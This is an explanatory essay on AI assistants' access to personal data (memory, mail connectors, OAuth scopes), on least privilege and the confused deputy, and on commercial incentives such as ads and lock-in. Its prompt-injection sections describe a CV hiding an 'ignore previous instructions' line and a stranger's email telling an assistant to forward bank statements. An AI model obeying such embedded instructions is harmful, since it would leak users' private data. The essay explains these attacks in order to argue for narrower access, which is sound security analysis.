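# Broad Access to Personal Data or Least Privilege: Commercial Incentives in the Design of AI Assistants

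## What a personal assistant can reach, and what least privilege asks of it

A personal AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks for one user. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude started as chat windows, but they now search mailboxes, open files, arrange meetings and send messages. For that they need personal context, which is information about the user such as email, files, calendar entries, photos and past conversations. People disagree about how much of it assistants should have. An assistant that sees more can usually do more, and its maker often earns more. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees OpenAI's products, on a personal agent "capable of helping you across everything in your life". Security engineers have advised the opposite since the 1970s.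 They recommend least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access it needs for its current task.

### How personal data reaches the model

A language model produces its answers from the text in its context window, a kind of working memory. Personal data gets there by four routes. The simplest is the prompt, where the user chooses each item to share by typing a question, pasting a letter or attaching a file. A memory feature gives the user less choice because it keeps information about them between conversations and supplies it to the model later.

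Connectors, which let an assistant read from or act in another service such as a mailbox, reach further. Olvera (2025) recounts in *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* that most people needed a separate product for this until Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such links, in November 2024. Olvera adds that the messages an assistant opens go into the context window and that the provider may then be able to see them, which users may not realise.

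To connect a mailbox to ChatGPT, the user signs in to the account and approves a list of permissions. Many services group these permissions into named bundles called OAuth scopes, such as one for reading all mail. The connection lasts until someone removes it. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, eligible users can also set a task to start automatically whenever a new Gmail message arrives, so the assistant may work in the mailbox while the user is asleep.

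The remaining route is a browser logged in to the user's accounts. When ChatGPT's agent reaches a login page, it pauses and the user takes over the virtual browser to type the password. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the system takes no screenshots during that time, but the cookies persist across sessions. The technology site Notebookcheck pointed out in August 2026 that such a cookie opens an account without the password or the second factor, and that it now sits on a computer in the cloud. On any site where the session is live, the browser has the same access as the user, and no list of scopes narrows it.

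### Reading, keeping and acting

The phrase "broad access" covers three things: how much the assistant can read, how much its maker keeps, and what the assistant can do without asking. These vary independently, as ChatGPT's settings show.

What ChatGPT can read in a mailbox depends on the access the user granted when connecting it. Approval settings change only when ChatGPT has to ask the user, so even the strictest setting leaves that access unchanged. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes anything. Intermediate settings let it read and take low-risk actions without asking. The most permissive setting, "Allow all actions", is available only for some apps and accounts, and OpenAI marks it as carrying elevated risk. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* gives sending an email as an example of an action that may need extra review.

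Separate controls govern what the assistant keeps. With memory switched on, ChatGPT may use eligible information from a connected Gmail account to personalise later conversations. Disconnecting the account stops future access but, according to OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*, does not delete existing chats or saved memories, which the user has to remove separately.

An assistant can be broad in one respect and narrow in another. *Agentic Email* (Fowler, 2026) describes an acquaintance's set-up in which an agent can read all the mail but has no internet connection, so it can send nothing and leaves draft replies in a plain text file for a person to review. OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, draws a related distinction in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. Excessive agency means an AI system's power to do damage when its model goes wrong,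 and OWASP traces it to surplus functions, permissions or autonomy. These causes cover what a system can read and do, but not what data it keeps, which is a large part of what worries people about privacy. These differences matter because a remedy for one kind of breadth may do nothing for another. An approval prompt before each email does not help someone who objects to the company's store of memories, and a strict deletion policy will not stop a fraudulent message from going out.

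### Least privilege and complete mediation

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for controlling what programs may do with stored information. They argued that because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, designers should follow principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. Under one of these, least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They compared this to the military rule of "need-to-know". The main reason they gave was to limit the damage from an accident or error, so the principle applies to legitimate programs as much as to malicious ones. They also noted that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to audit because fewer held it.

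Least privilege depends on a companion principle, complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object against the authority of whoever requests it. A narrow grant limits nothing if the program can bypass that check. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. A similar worry arises when a user approves mailbox access in March for one purpose and an assistant relies on that permission in September for another.

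They wanted a system to grant no access by default and to require a justification for each permission added. A mistake in such a system tends to block legitimate access, which someone soon notices. If a system instead allows everything that isn't prohibited, a mistake tends to allow access that should have been blocked, and this may go unnoticed for a long time.

Two of their remarks partly support broad access. They wrote that protection must be easy to use, so that people apply it routinely and correctly. A scheme that constantly interrupts its users fails this standard, however little access it grants. They also offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A designer who departs from one should make sure that the resulting trouble is accounted for or unimportant. On this reading, a company that gives its assistant access to a whole mailbox has not necessarily made a mistake,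 but it owes an explanation of what happens when the assistant goes wrong.

Least privilege also does not control what happens to information after a program has properly received it. Saltzer and Schroeder treated that as a separate problem, which they called "putting strings on information". Their example was a tax adviser who needs a client's income figures but must not pass them to a firm that prepares mailing lists. Computer systems that could enforce such restrictions were rare in 1975, and their mechanisms were incomplete.

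### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Ordinary computers mostly do not follow least privilege. A program on a Unix machine can normally open any file that the person who started it can open, without presenting a credential. Miller, Yee and Shapiro called this ambient authority in *Capability Myths Demolished*, and compared it to a world without keys, where doors open when the right person walks up. An AI assistant has ambient authority when it can use all of its user's access merely by naming a resource, such as a folder or a recipient.

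*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, ran a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run). The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record statistics, but the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and Tymshare lost the billing information.

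Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who had started it and its own licence. The compiler could not mark which of the two a given action relied on, though every line of its code had been correct when written. A confused deputy is a program of this sort that someone has tricked into misusing its access. Tymshare's engineers tried patching the rule for opening a file, which grew until it needed fourteen logical operators. They also added a command for switching between the two authorities, but it soon proved inadequate because some applications needed more than two.

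Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder had defined as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to a particular object. The ticket identifies the object and authorises its use in one step. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for it. In an AI assistant, "capability" here means a permission to perform a given action on a given resource, not the model's skill. The permission is held outside the model's reach. The research system CaMeL is one attempt to build an agent this way.

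Some engineers long regarded capabilities as just another way to list who may use what. Miller and colleagues argued that this ignores how permissions change while programs run, and Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two approaches are fundamentally different. But Miller and colleagues conceded that even with capabilities, a program can still become a confused deputy if it tries each one it holds until one works.

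### Prompt injection

An AI assistant is easier to confuse than a compiler because the model can take text that the assistant reads, such as an email, as an instruction. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. Without any access to the recruiter's system, one candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

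Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which programmers learned to fix by keeping commands and data strictly separate. David C thinks it very likely that the same fix won't work for language models, but doesn't claim to have proved it. A language model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text before it, and nothing in that process separates instructions from material to read. Training and labelling can make an attack harder, but David C still calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", and developers should assume that a successful attacker can do whatever the model's tools can do. Prompt injection still ranks first in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models, and excessive agency ranks third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

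### The dental appointment

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the date of a dental appointment in the mailbox and confirm it with the clinic. The assistant needs to read one message and send one reply to one address. The usual connection grants much more access. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) reported that ChatGPT requests the gmail.modify scope for Gmail, which Google defines as permission to read, compose and send email from the account. The scope does not allow immediate, permanent deletion.

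| | What the errand needs | What the Gmail connection grants |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | One message from the clinic | Every message in the mailbox |
| Sending | One reply to the clinic's address | Mail to any address |
| Changing | Nothing | Moving mail to the trash, among other changes |
| Duration | Until the reply has gone | Until someone removes the connection |

The same is true of ChatGPT's access to Outlook. The permissions in OpenAI's *Outlook email and calendar app for ChatGPT* include reading, changing and sending mail, and extend to shared mailboxes, contacts and mailbox settings. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope possible, but none of its Gmail scopes is limited to a single recipient.

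Suppose a stranger sends the user an email with "dental appointment" in the subject line and, in the body, an instruction to collect the user's bank statements and forward them to an outside address. The assistant finds the email in a search. If the model follows the instruction and no further check stops it, its broad access lets it do everything the stranger asked. OWASP's entry on excessive agency describes almost the same case, with an assistant that was only supposed to summarise incoming mail. An assistant that could write only to the clinic could not forward the statements. Least privilege limits the damage from mistakes but does not prevent them, so this assistant might still confirm the wrong date if the stranger had forged a message from the clinic.

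The middle column of the table is less simple than it looks because nobody knows which message is the right one until something has searched the mailbox. The assistant therefore seems to need access to all the mail to find one message. The mail service could run the search instead and give the model only the most likely match, but somebody has to design that arrangement and decide what happens when the match is wrong.

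Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that the developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list its permissions in advance, but an agent's needs become known only when the user states a task. Those needs may change with the user's next sentence. If the user goes on to ask whether the appointment clashes with a trip, the assistant needs the calendar too, and by then its context window may already contain the stranger's email. Christodorescu and colleagues note that resetting the context before working out the new permissions would be safer, but the assistant would lose what it had learned.

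Supporters of broad access would give the assistant the whole mailbox and anything else the user will connect, because any of it may be relevant to the next request. Supporters of least privilege would let it read only the clinic's message and reply only to the clinic, and would withdraw both permissions once it has replied. Supporters of broad access with checks before actions would let it read the whole mailbox but require a person or an automatic control to approve the confirmation before it is sent.

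## The case for broad access: an assistant that knows its user

A chatbot that knows nothing about its user can give good advice only after the user types in the relevant facts, and gathering them is often most of the work. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, written for OpenAI in 2025, Simo described this as the limit of chat, where people still have to give specific instructions and understand what the AI can do. Supporters of broad access want the assistant to gather the facts too. To do that, it has to look wherever the facts are, and users often can't name those places in advance.

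The model for such a product is the human executive assistant. According to Fortune, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Microsoft's founder Bill Gates and Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, have long argued that filling this role will be AI's most valuable use for consumers. A good human assistant knows which airline the employer avoids and which cousin is coming to stay, mostly without having been told. That assistant also holds a worrying amount of power. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, who had looked into hiring a personal assistant and found that "few of our existing structures support intermediate permissions". An assistant with full authority could defraud the employer, but could do little of use without it. Askell wondered whether AI agents might change that. Supporters of broad access can fairly reply that, until something does, an assistant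 needs broad access to be useful.

### The tyre shop

Google made the product argument most fully in January 2026, when it released a test version of Personal Intelligence to paying subscribers in the United States. The feature lets Google's assistant, Gemini, draw on a user's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search history. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), the Google vice-president responsible for the Gemini app, describes standing in line to buy tyres for the family's 2019 Honda minivan without knowing the size. Gemini supplied it, which Woodward concedes any chatbot could have done. It then suggested one type of tyre for daily driving and another for all weathers, referring to family road trips to Oklahoma that it had found in Photos, and added ratings and prices. When Woodward needed the licence plate number at the counter, Gemini read it from a photograph.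 It also searched Gmail to find out which version of the van the family owned.

The road trips support broad access more strongly than the licence plate does. Woodward knew the van had a plate and asked for the number, which a narrower system could have provided by searching his photo library for a plate and returning seven characters. Nobody asked about Oklahoma, and someone listing the data needed to buy tyres would probably have left out holiday photographs. They proved relevant only because the assistant could look at them. This is the hardest part of the case for broad access to answer, because least privilege grants only what a task needs and so assumes that somebody knows what the task needs.

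Google's technical account, *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), gives a more elaborate example, in which a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. Gemini searches recent emails for the hotel reservation and the flight's arrival time. It also checks past restaurant bookings to learn what the user likes, looks up places the user has saved, and may use photos, earlier chats, Search queries and YouTube history. The request mentions a trip and a hotel, and Gemini selects the other information based on what it predicts would improve the answer. Venkatachary expects personal information to eventually reach Gemini as "a continuous stream of context to inform every interaction".

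Woodward also argues that Google can do this with less exposure than its rivals. Users' emails and photos are already on Google's computers, so they don't have to send them to another company to get a personal assistant. The connection is off by default, and users choose which apps to link. The argument about exposure is sound as far as storage is concerned, because mail that is also held by a second company could leak from there too. But it doesn't address what happens when Gemini reads a private email and a stranger's email in the same context window. Fortune noted that the same store of data gives Google an advantage that competitors may struggle to match, which is one of several ways personal context is worth money.

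Woodward writes that although Gemini can read a user's inbox and photo library, Google does not train its models directly on them, only on limited information such as prompts and responses. Venkatachary also lists "summaries, excerpts and inferences" used to answer a prompt. An excerpt from an email can therefore enter training if Gemini used it in a reply, although Woodward adds that Google first takes steps to filter or obscure personal data in the conversation.

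### How a memory feature works

Personal Intelligence mostly reads data that other products have already stored. A memory feature creates its own store, usually as text kept outside the model, and does not change the model itself.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the several methods ChatGPT combines to remember information about users. The oldest is a list of saved memories. If a user asks ChatGPT to remember that they are vegetarian, it stores that fact separately from the conversation. It can also save details without being asked. The list is dependable and easy to inspect, but it leaves out anything that did not seem worth saving at the time.

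A newer method keeps a continually updated summary of what ChatGPT has learned about the user. A summary fits far more information into a small space, but it loses detail, and any mistake in it can affect many later answers. ChatGPT can also use past conversations directly. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food, which may influence ChatGPT's suggestion when the user later asks what to have for lunch. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT doesn't retain every detail of past chats and advises people to save anything they want it to always remember.

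Suppose the user in the dental example told ChatGPT in spring that they can only manage appointments after four o'clock, then asked it in autumn to arrange a check-up. OpenAI says that ChatGPT looks for earlier context only when this is likely to improve the response, so the software first has to determine whether earlier context is relevant. If it looks, it can find the remark in a saved memory, the summary or the old chat. The software then adds the remark to the context window with the request, and the model proposes half past four. If the software misses the remark, nothing in the context window indicates that information is missing, and the model might confidently propose ten in the morning.

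ChatGPT's memory can draw on uploaded files and connected apps, depending on the user's plan and region. Remembered information can also leave ChatGPT, which may use a user's location or diet to write a more useful web search. ChatGPT can list sources under a reply, but OpenAI cautions that the list may omit some of what shaped the reply. The summary in the settings is also incomplete.

OpenAI offers a narrower form of memory, a project-only setting in which chats can draw on others in the same project but on nothing outside it. A person planning a divorce could use it to keep those conversations separate from the ones about holidays. But the assistant would then help plan holidays without any information about the divorce, which is the sort of change in circumstances it ought to take into account.

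### Finding one message in a whole mailbox

An assistant has to select which personal data to give its model, because there is often too much to include everything. According to Venkatachary, Gemini 3 could take in one million tokens at a time, while a user's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. For example, a mailbox of 60,000 messages averaging 400 tokens each comes to 24 million tokens, or 24 full context windows, before any photos are counted. Google calls this selection "context packing". Venkatachary lists its ingredients, including tool use and a form of search called dense retrieval, but does not describe the design in detail.

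Before anyone asks a question, the mail service builds an index that records which messages contain each word. A search for "dental appointment" will then find the clinic's message if it used those words, but not if it said "We look forward to seeing you on the 14th". Dense retrieval handles this by using a neural network to convert each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The network is trained to give passages with similar meanings similar embeddings.

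When the user asks for the date of the appointment, the model writes one or more search queries, and the same kind of network converts each query into an embedding. The system then scores passages by how closely their embeddings point in the same direction as the query's. A common measure, for a query q and a passage d, is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

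A score near 1 means a close match and a score near 0 means little connection. Many systems combine this score with the keyword results and favour recent messages, and some use a second, slower model to reorder the best candidates. The software then copies the top few passages into the context window, where the model reads them and either answers or searches again. If the software copies five messages of average length, the model reads 2,000 tokens out of 24 million.

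The model reads very little of the mailbox, but the search still has to cover all of it. Large systems use shortcuts to avoid scoring most passages individually, but they cannot find a message that is missing from the index. Later messages can also change earlier ones. If a clinic set an appointment in March and moved it in April, an assistant restricted to the March message would report it accurately and send the patient on the wrong day. To give the date with any confidence, the system has to check that no later message changes it.

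An assistant that needs to search a whole mailbox can use the index that a service such as Gmail already keeps for the owner, so neither the model nor the company that runs the assistant needs a copy of the mail. Supporters of broad access sometimes overstate what the need for a complete search justifies.

Their opponents can overstate the remedy too. Each search may return only five messages, but the model writes the queries, and it can write as many as the system permits. If a malicious email persuades it to search for bank statements, the next five messages it retrieves will be bank statements. Limiting the passages returned by each search saves space in the context window, but it limits access only if something other than the model also controls which searches may run. The restaurant example shows how difficult that control would be. A rule that allowed only searches plainly connected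 to the words of the request would have blocked the search of old dinner bookings that made the answer personal.

### Help that nobody has asked for

In all of these cases the user asks a question first, but companies now sell assistants that start work without one. An early example was ChatGPT Pulse. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Pulse for Pro users, bringing proactive updates* (2025) reports that it did research overnight and delivered a personal briefing each morning, based on the user's conversations, feedback and connected apps.

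OpenAI went much further on 29 September 2026 with dots, which its *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and works across the apps that the user connects. Fried's *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (2026) reported from the launch that Altman called the product "the real deal version of AI we've always imagined". According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and learns how the user likes to work, so what someone told a chatbot last year can guide an agent that now acts for them. Since late October, dots have also texted some American subscribers updates that might be relevant.

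Dots were at first a product for heavy users. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) noted that a personal account needed ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month. In *Dots opens up*, Altman told Ortiz (2026) that dots used a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI learn how people used them. On 2 December OpenAI added dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide at no extra charge, crediting more efficient models.

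OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of what the company thinks people will want. A dot may detect that a television bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, start a refund request. OpenAI writes that dots "find ways to help before you ask". Meta makes a similar offer with its rival agent, Muse. The reviewer in TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data* credited it with finding an important email that had gone unnoticed.

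Such help is hard to provide under task-scoped access, which is granted for one task, limited to what that task needs and withdrawn when the task is over. A system can derive those limits from a request such as the one about the dental appointment, but the owner of the television has requested nothing. The refund becomes a task only after the dot has read the receipt and compared prices, and by then it has already used the access. The owner also could not have authorised access to that one receipt beforehand, because the service is valuable for checking purchases that the owner has stopped thinking about.

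Not all background work is so open-ended, as some of OpenAI's other examples show.

| Example | What the assistant reads before it can notice anything | What it needs in order to act |
|---|---|---|
| An internet bill goes up | Bills from one provider | Web access to compare offers |
| A suitable flat comes on the market | Public listings, and the user's budget and preferences | A way to alert the user |
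| Two volunteer shifts clash | The schedule for one event | Permission to change that schedule |
| A recent purchase gets cheaper | Receipts from any shop, and current prices | One refund request to one shop |

A user who asks a dot to watch the internet bill has made a request with no end date, but access to one provider's bills would cover it. The same holds for automations that start when something changes in a connected app. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give the example of a summary that ChatGPT prepares whenever new information arrives in a channel the user has told it to monitor, so access can be limited to that channel. Only the purchases in the last row require reading messages from senders who aren't known in advance, and an assistant told simply to be helpful would need to read even more widely.

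Even there, the dot needs broad access almost entirely for reading. By the time it asks for approval, it knows the shop, the product and the sum, so permission to send one refund request would be enough. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users set a dot's goals and limit what it may do on its own. The case for proactive help therefore strongly supports letting an assistant read widely, but gives much weaker support for letting it act freely.

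### Whether more data keeps helping

The range of personal data that assistants can connect to is growing quickly. In the autumn of 2026 alone, according to the release notes, OpenAI added credit reports, iCloud mail and calendars, and a plugin that takes meeting notes. It also extended a feature that reads bank and investment accounts to free users. The argument for connecting everything would be simple if each new source added as much value as the last.

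Some sources overlap. A flight that appears in the mailbox usually appears in the calendar too, so an assistant that can read one gains little from the other. Other sources are more useful together. Gemini needed Photos for the minivan's plate and Gmail for its version, and a shop that wanted both details would have got only one from either source alone. The benefit of adding a source depends on the task and on what the assistant can already access, so there is no general reason to expect it to shrink at a steady rate.

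More data also gives an assistant more chances to retrieve the wrong thing. Suppose a search system returns five results and ranks one irrelevant message in every 10,000 above the message the user needs. In a mailbox of 20,000 messages, about two rank above the right one, so it still appears in the results. In a mailbox of 60,000, about six do, and the right message drops out. If the search also covers photos, old chats and meeting notes, for a total of 240,000 items, about 24 rank above it. Better ranking or a longer list of results would help, and so would searching only the mailbox when the question is about mail. An assistant with access to all of a user's data can therefore still do best by searching only a small part of it for a given question.

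An assistant can also find accurate information and still use it badly. Venkatachary's paper includes an unusually frank list of Gemini's known faults, several of which come from giving a true fact too much weight. Google calls this "tunnel vision". A user who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. Another asks what socks to buy and is told only about running socks because there is a marathon in their diary. Both users would probably have received a more useful answer without the personal data. An email about someone's job can also lead Gemini to mention repeatedly that they are a software engineer.

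Other errors arise because a record shows what happened but not why. Gemini may recommend more concerts after finding a receipt for heavy metal tickets that were a present for the user's brother. Woodward describes a parent whose hundreds of photos from a golf course suggest a love of golf, when the parent was there for their son. More photos from the same course would only strengthen the false conclusion.

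Yet some of the faults on Google's list are arguments for broader access. Gemini might recommend the sequel to a book that the user sent back the next day, because it found the order confirmation but not the return. It might suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner because nothing it retrieved mentioned the divorce. In both cases the assistant lacked information that an extra source, or a better search of the existing ones, could have supplied. A supporter of broad access can therefore accept the whole list and still argue that half-informed assistants are worse than well-informed ones. This argument works for the book but is less persuasive for the divorce, since many people would not want to give the assistant access to the messages that would have revealed it.

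Fortune reported that Gemini already uses Personal Intelligence only when it predicts that doing so will help, and ChatGPT treats its memory the same way. One reason is speed; Venkatachary notes that personal questions take longer to process than general ones. Users can correct what an assistant gets wrong about them, but Gemini sometimes misses these corrections. Someone who has said they don't usually eat steak may still get a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

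Google's launch documents do not show how often personal data improves an answer or how often it spoils one. Woodward says that Google tested the feature extensively but reports no results. Venkatachary gives no error rates for the faults on the list and no comparison between answers with and without personal data. OpenAI's guide to ChatGPT's memory describes what the feature does but has no figures for how well it works. These are company statements, supported by examples that the companies chose. The tyre shop example shows that broad access can help, but a single example cannot establish how often it helps or harms.

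Google is well placed to test whether personal data improves Gemini's answers. Gemini already lets users regenerate a reply without personalisation, so the same model answers the same question both ways. People presumably use this option when the first answer has annoyed them, so counting their choices would make personalisation look worse than it is. A fairer test would pick requests at random and answer each with no personal data, with one connected source, and with all connected sources. Users would have to judge the answers, since an outsider can't tell whether someone wanted, for example, a tour of Australian coffee shops.

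## How personal context turns into revenue

Personal context can earn money for a company even when it adds little to an answer. People may subscribe to get an assistant that reads their mail, or stay with one because it remembers years of conversations. The company may also use those conversations to choose advertisements or train later models. A company that already runs the user's email service also has an advantage over rivals that must ask for access.

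### Subscriptions and metered use

The most direct route is to put features that need personal data into paid plans. Google first offered Personal Intelligence to paying subscribers, and OpenAI sold dots only through more expensive plans before adding them to Plus. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and listed subscriptions, commerce and metered access for developers among its main sources.

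These launches suggest that the companies expect people to pay for an assistant that uses their personal data. They don't show how much people pay for that alone, because the same subscription also removes ads and raises usage limits. To find out, a company would have to sell the same plan with and without connected apps. OpenAI has also opened some of these features to free users, such as connecting bank accounts, so it evidently sees value in them beyond the subscription fee.

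How a company charges affects how much it wants its assistant to read. Under a flat monthly fee, OpenAI earns the same whether a dot reads five emails or five thousand, but the extra reading adds to OpenAI's computing bill. The company gains from access that persuades people to subscribe, but has a reason to keep each search small. Under metered pricing, the customer pays for each token, so the seller gains from broad reading and the customer has a reason to limit it. At a fixed price per token, reading the whole 24-million-token mailbox described earlier would cost 12,000 times as much as reading five messages of average length.

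### What people lose when they leave

*AI Agents and Memory*, a brief from the think tank New America, argues that as models become similar in quality, companies will compete on context instead. It describes a "context flywheel", in which an assistant becomes more personal, and therefore harder to leave, as it collects more context. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot*, from the newsletter Tech and Social Cohesion (2026), makes the same argument by comparing assistants to social media, which people found hard to leave because their friends were there and their feeds had adapted to them.

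The comparison with social networks is only partly right, because an assistant's memory concerns one person and could in principle move with that person. Someone who leaves a social network loses touch with the people who stay, and exporting a file doesn't restore those connections.

Connected apps create less lock-in than memory does. When a user cancels ChatGPT, their mail stays in Gmail, and they can connect another assistant to it in a few minutes. But OpenAI holds the saved note that they can only manage appointments after four o'clock, so a new assistant will suggest morning times until they explain again. One such correction is easy, but someone who has used an assistant every day for two years may have hundreds to make, and won't remember most of them until the new assistant makes a mistake.

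Companies have started to help people bring their history with them when they switch assistants. According to Google's *ICYMI* (2026), Gemini users can import ZIP files of their chats from other assistants and summaries those assistants have written. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that Meta also imports chat files, that Claude accepts a memory summary, and that most major chatbots let users download their conversations. Shanklin (2026), in *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*, found switching simple for anyone who knows where to look.

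These tools weaken lock-in, but less than Shanklin's headline suggests. A summary leaves out detail, and the one ChatGPT shows its users is already incomplete. Full transcripts contain more, but the new assistant still has to find the right remark in them. The user must also rebuild any automations and approve every connection again, because permission to read a mailbox, for example, applies only to the app that obtained it.

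Importing also leaves more companies with the data. When a user moves from ChatGPT to Gemini, Google holds what the user told OpenAI, and OpenAI keeps its copy until the user deletes it. MediaPost's *Google Lets Users 'Import Memories' Into Gemini* (2026) predicted a substantial impact for advertisers. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, has built a tool to show that people can move their AI data without giving up their privacy.

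Article 20 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable form and take it elsewhere. European regulators' 2017 guidance excludes data the company has inferred. A user can therefore demand the transcripts, but the profile an assistant has derived from them may not be covered, and that profile is much of what makes it hard to leave. New America proposes requiring memory systems to let users transfer their history between platforms, with consent they can withdraw and separate permissions for each topic. It would first let users see what an assistant remembers, since otherwise they could move the data without knowing what it contained.

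Neither New America nor Tech and Social Cohesion measures how many people stay with an assistant because of its memory. The import tools are indirect evidence that some do, since Google would have little reason to build one unless it thought stored context was keeping people with its rivals. The companies could test this by comparing cancellation rates among similar users with memory on and off, before and after a competitor introduced an import tool.

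### Advertising

Advertising offers the clearest figures. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Their annualized revenue had reached $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, on 30 November. The $3 billion rate may not last, since it is based on one of the busiest shopping days of the year, but even $2 billion is double the August rate. The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

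EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains how OpenAI chooses ads for a ChatGPT conversation. Software converts the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that also help an assistant search a mailbox, and looks for ads with similar embeddings. A language model trained for this task also reads the conversation and suggests ads. OpenAI then ranks the eligible ads by several factors, including relevance and the advertiser's bid.

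In most campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or use bidding tuned to an outcome such as a sale, so a better guess about the user is worth money. As an invented example, suppose an advertiser pays $2 a click to reach people who ask ChatGPT for help choosing a bed. If ten in every thousand click on an ad chosen from the current chat alone, OpenAI earns $20. If ChatGPT also remembers that a user is about to move into a small flat, it can show an ad for a folding bed. If using memory this way raises clicks to fifteen per thousand, OpenAI earns $30. OpenAI has not published a comparison of ads chosen with and without memory.

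The real gain from reading a user's email could be smaller, because people who ask a chatbot for shopping advice tend to explain what they want. OpenAI tells advertisers that users describe their goals, priorities and constraints. An ad system may therefore get most of what it needs from the current chat alone. This gives a company that sells ads a strong reason to read the conversation, but it is less certain that reading the user's email as well would be worthwhile.

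Under the current rules in OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads may appear for adults on the Free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan, but not on Plus, Pro or the business and education plans. If a user has personalised ads switched on, the system may use past chats and memory to choose ads, though the user can turn off that source separately. With personalisation off, it still uses the current chat. OpenAI does not place ads near conversations about health or politics, and advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks. Personalised ads are not yet available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

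Free users can also opt out of ads, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

Sources differ on whether ChatGPT's memory already affects ads. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reported in August that memories from earlier chats played no part yet, and that OpenAI would ask users before personalising their ads. According to OpenAI's own rules, it has used past chats and memory for ads since February. The practice varies by country, which may explain the difference.

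OpenAI's rules for ads do not mention connected mailboxes. But ChatGPT's memory can take in information from a connected Gmail account, and memory can inform ads. OpenAI should say explicitly whether a fact from an email can reach the ad system this way. This is less pressing for dots because they come with ad-free plans, although *ChatGPT Shows Ads* notes that OpenAI has not ruled out ads on other paid plans.

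OpenAI also promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The separate systems support that promise, but they don't keep the conversation from the ad system, which has to read it to work.

The other large companies have made different choices. Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads and posts, excluding subjects such as health, religion and politics. The change did not at first apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Google once scanned personal Gmail messages to choose ads, but announced in 2017 that it would stop. Anthropic sells no advertising. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no advertising plan or sponsored answers in the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public.

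### Training on what users do

A company can also use conversations to improve its models. Suppose a user asks for the date of a dental appointment, the assistant gives last year's, and the user says it's the wrong one. Exchanges like this, with a real request, a mistake and a correction, are hard to find on the public web or to commission from paid testers. If enough users contribute them, the next model may make fewer such mistakes, and the company can sell it to everyone.

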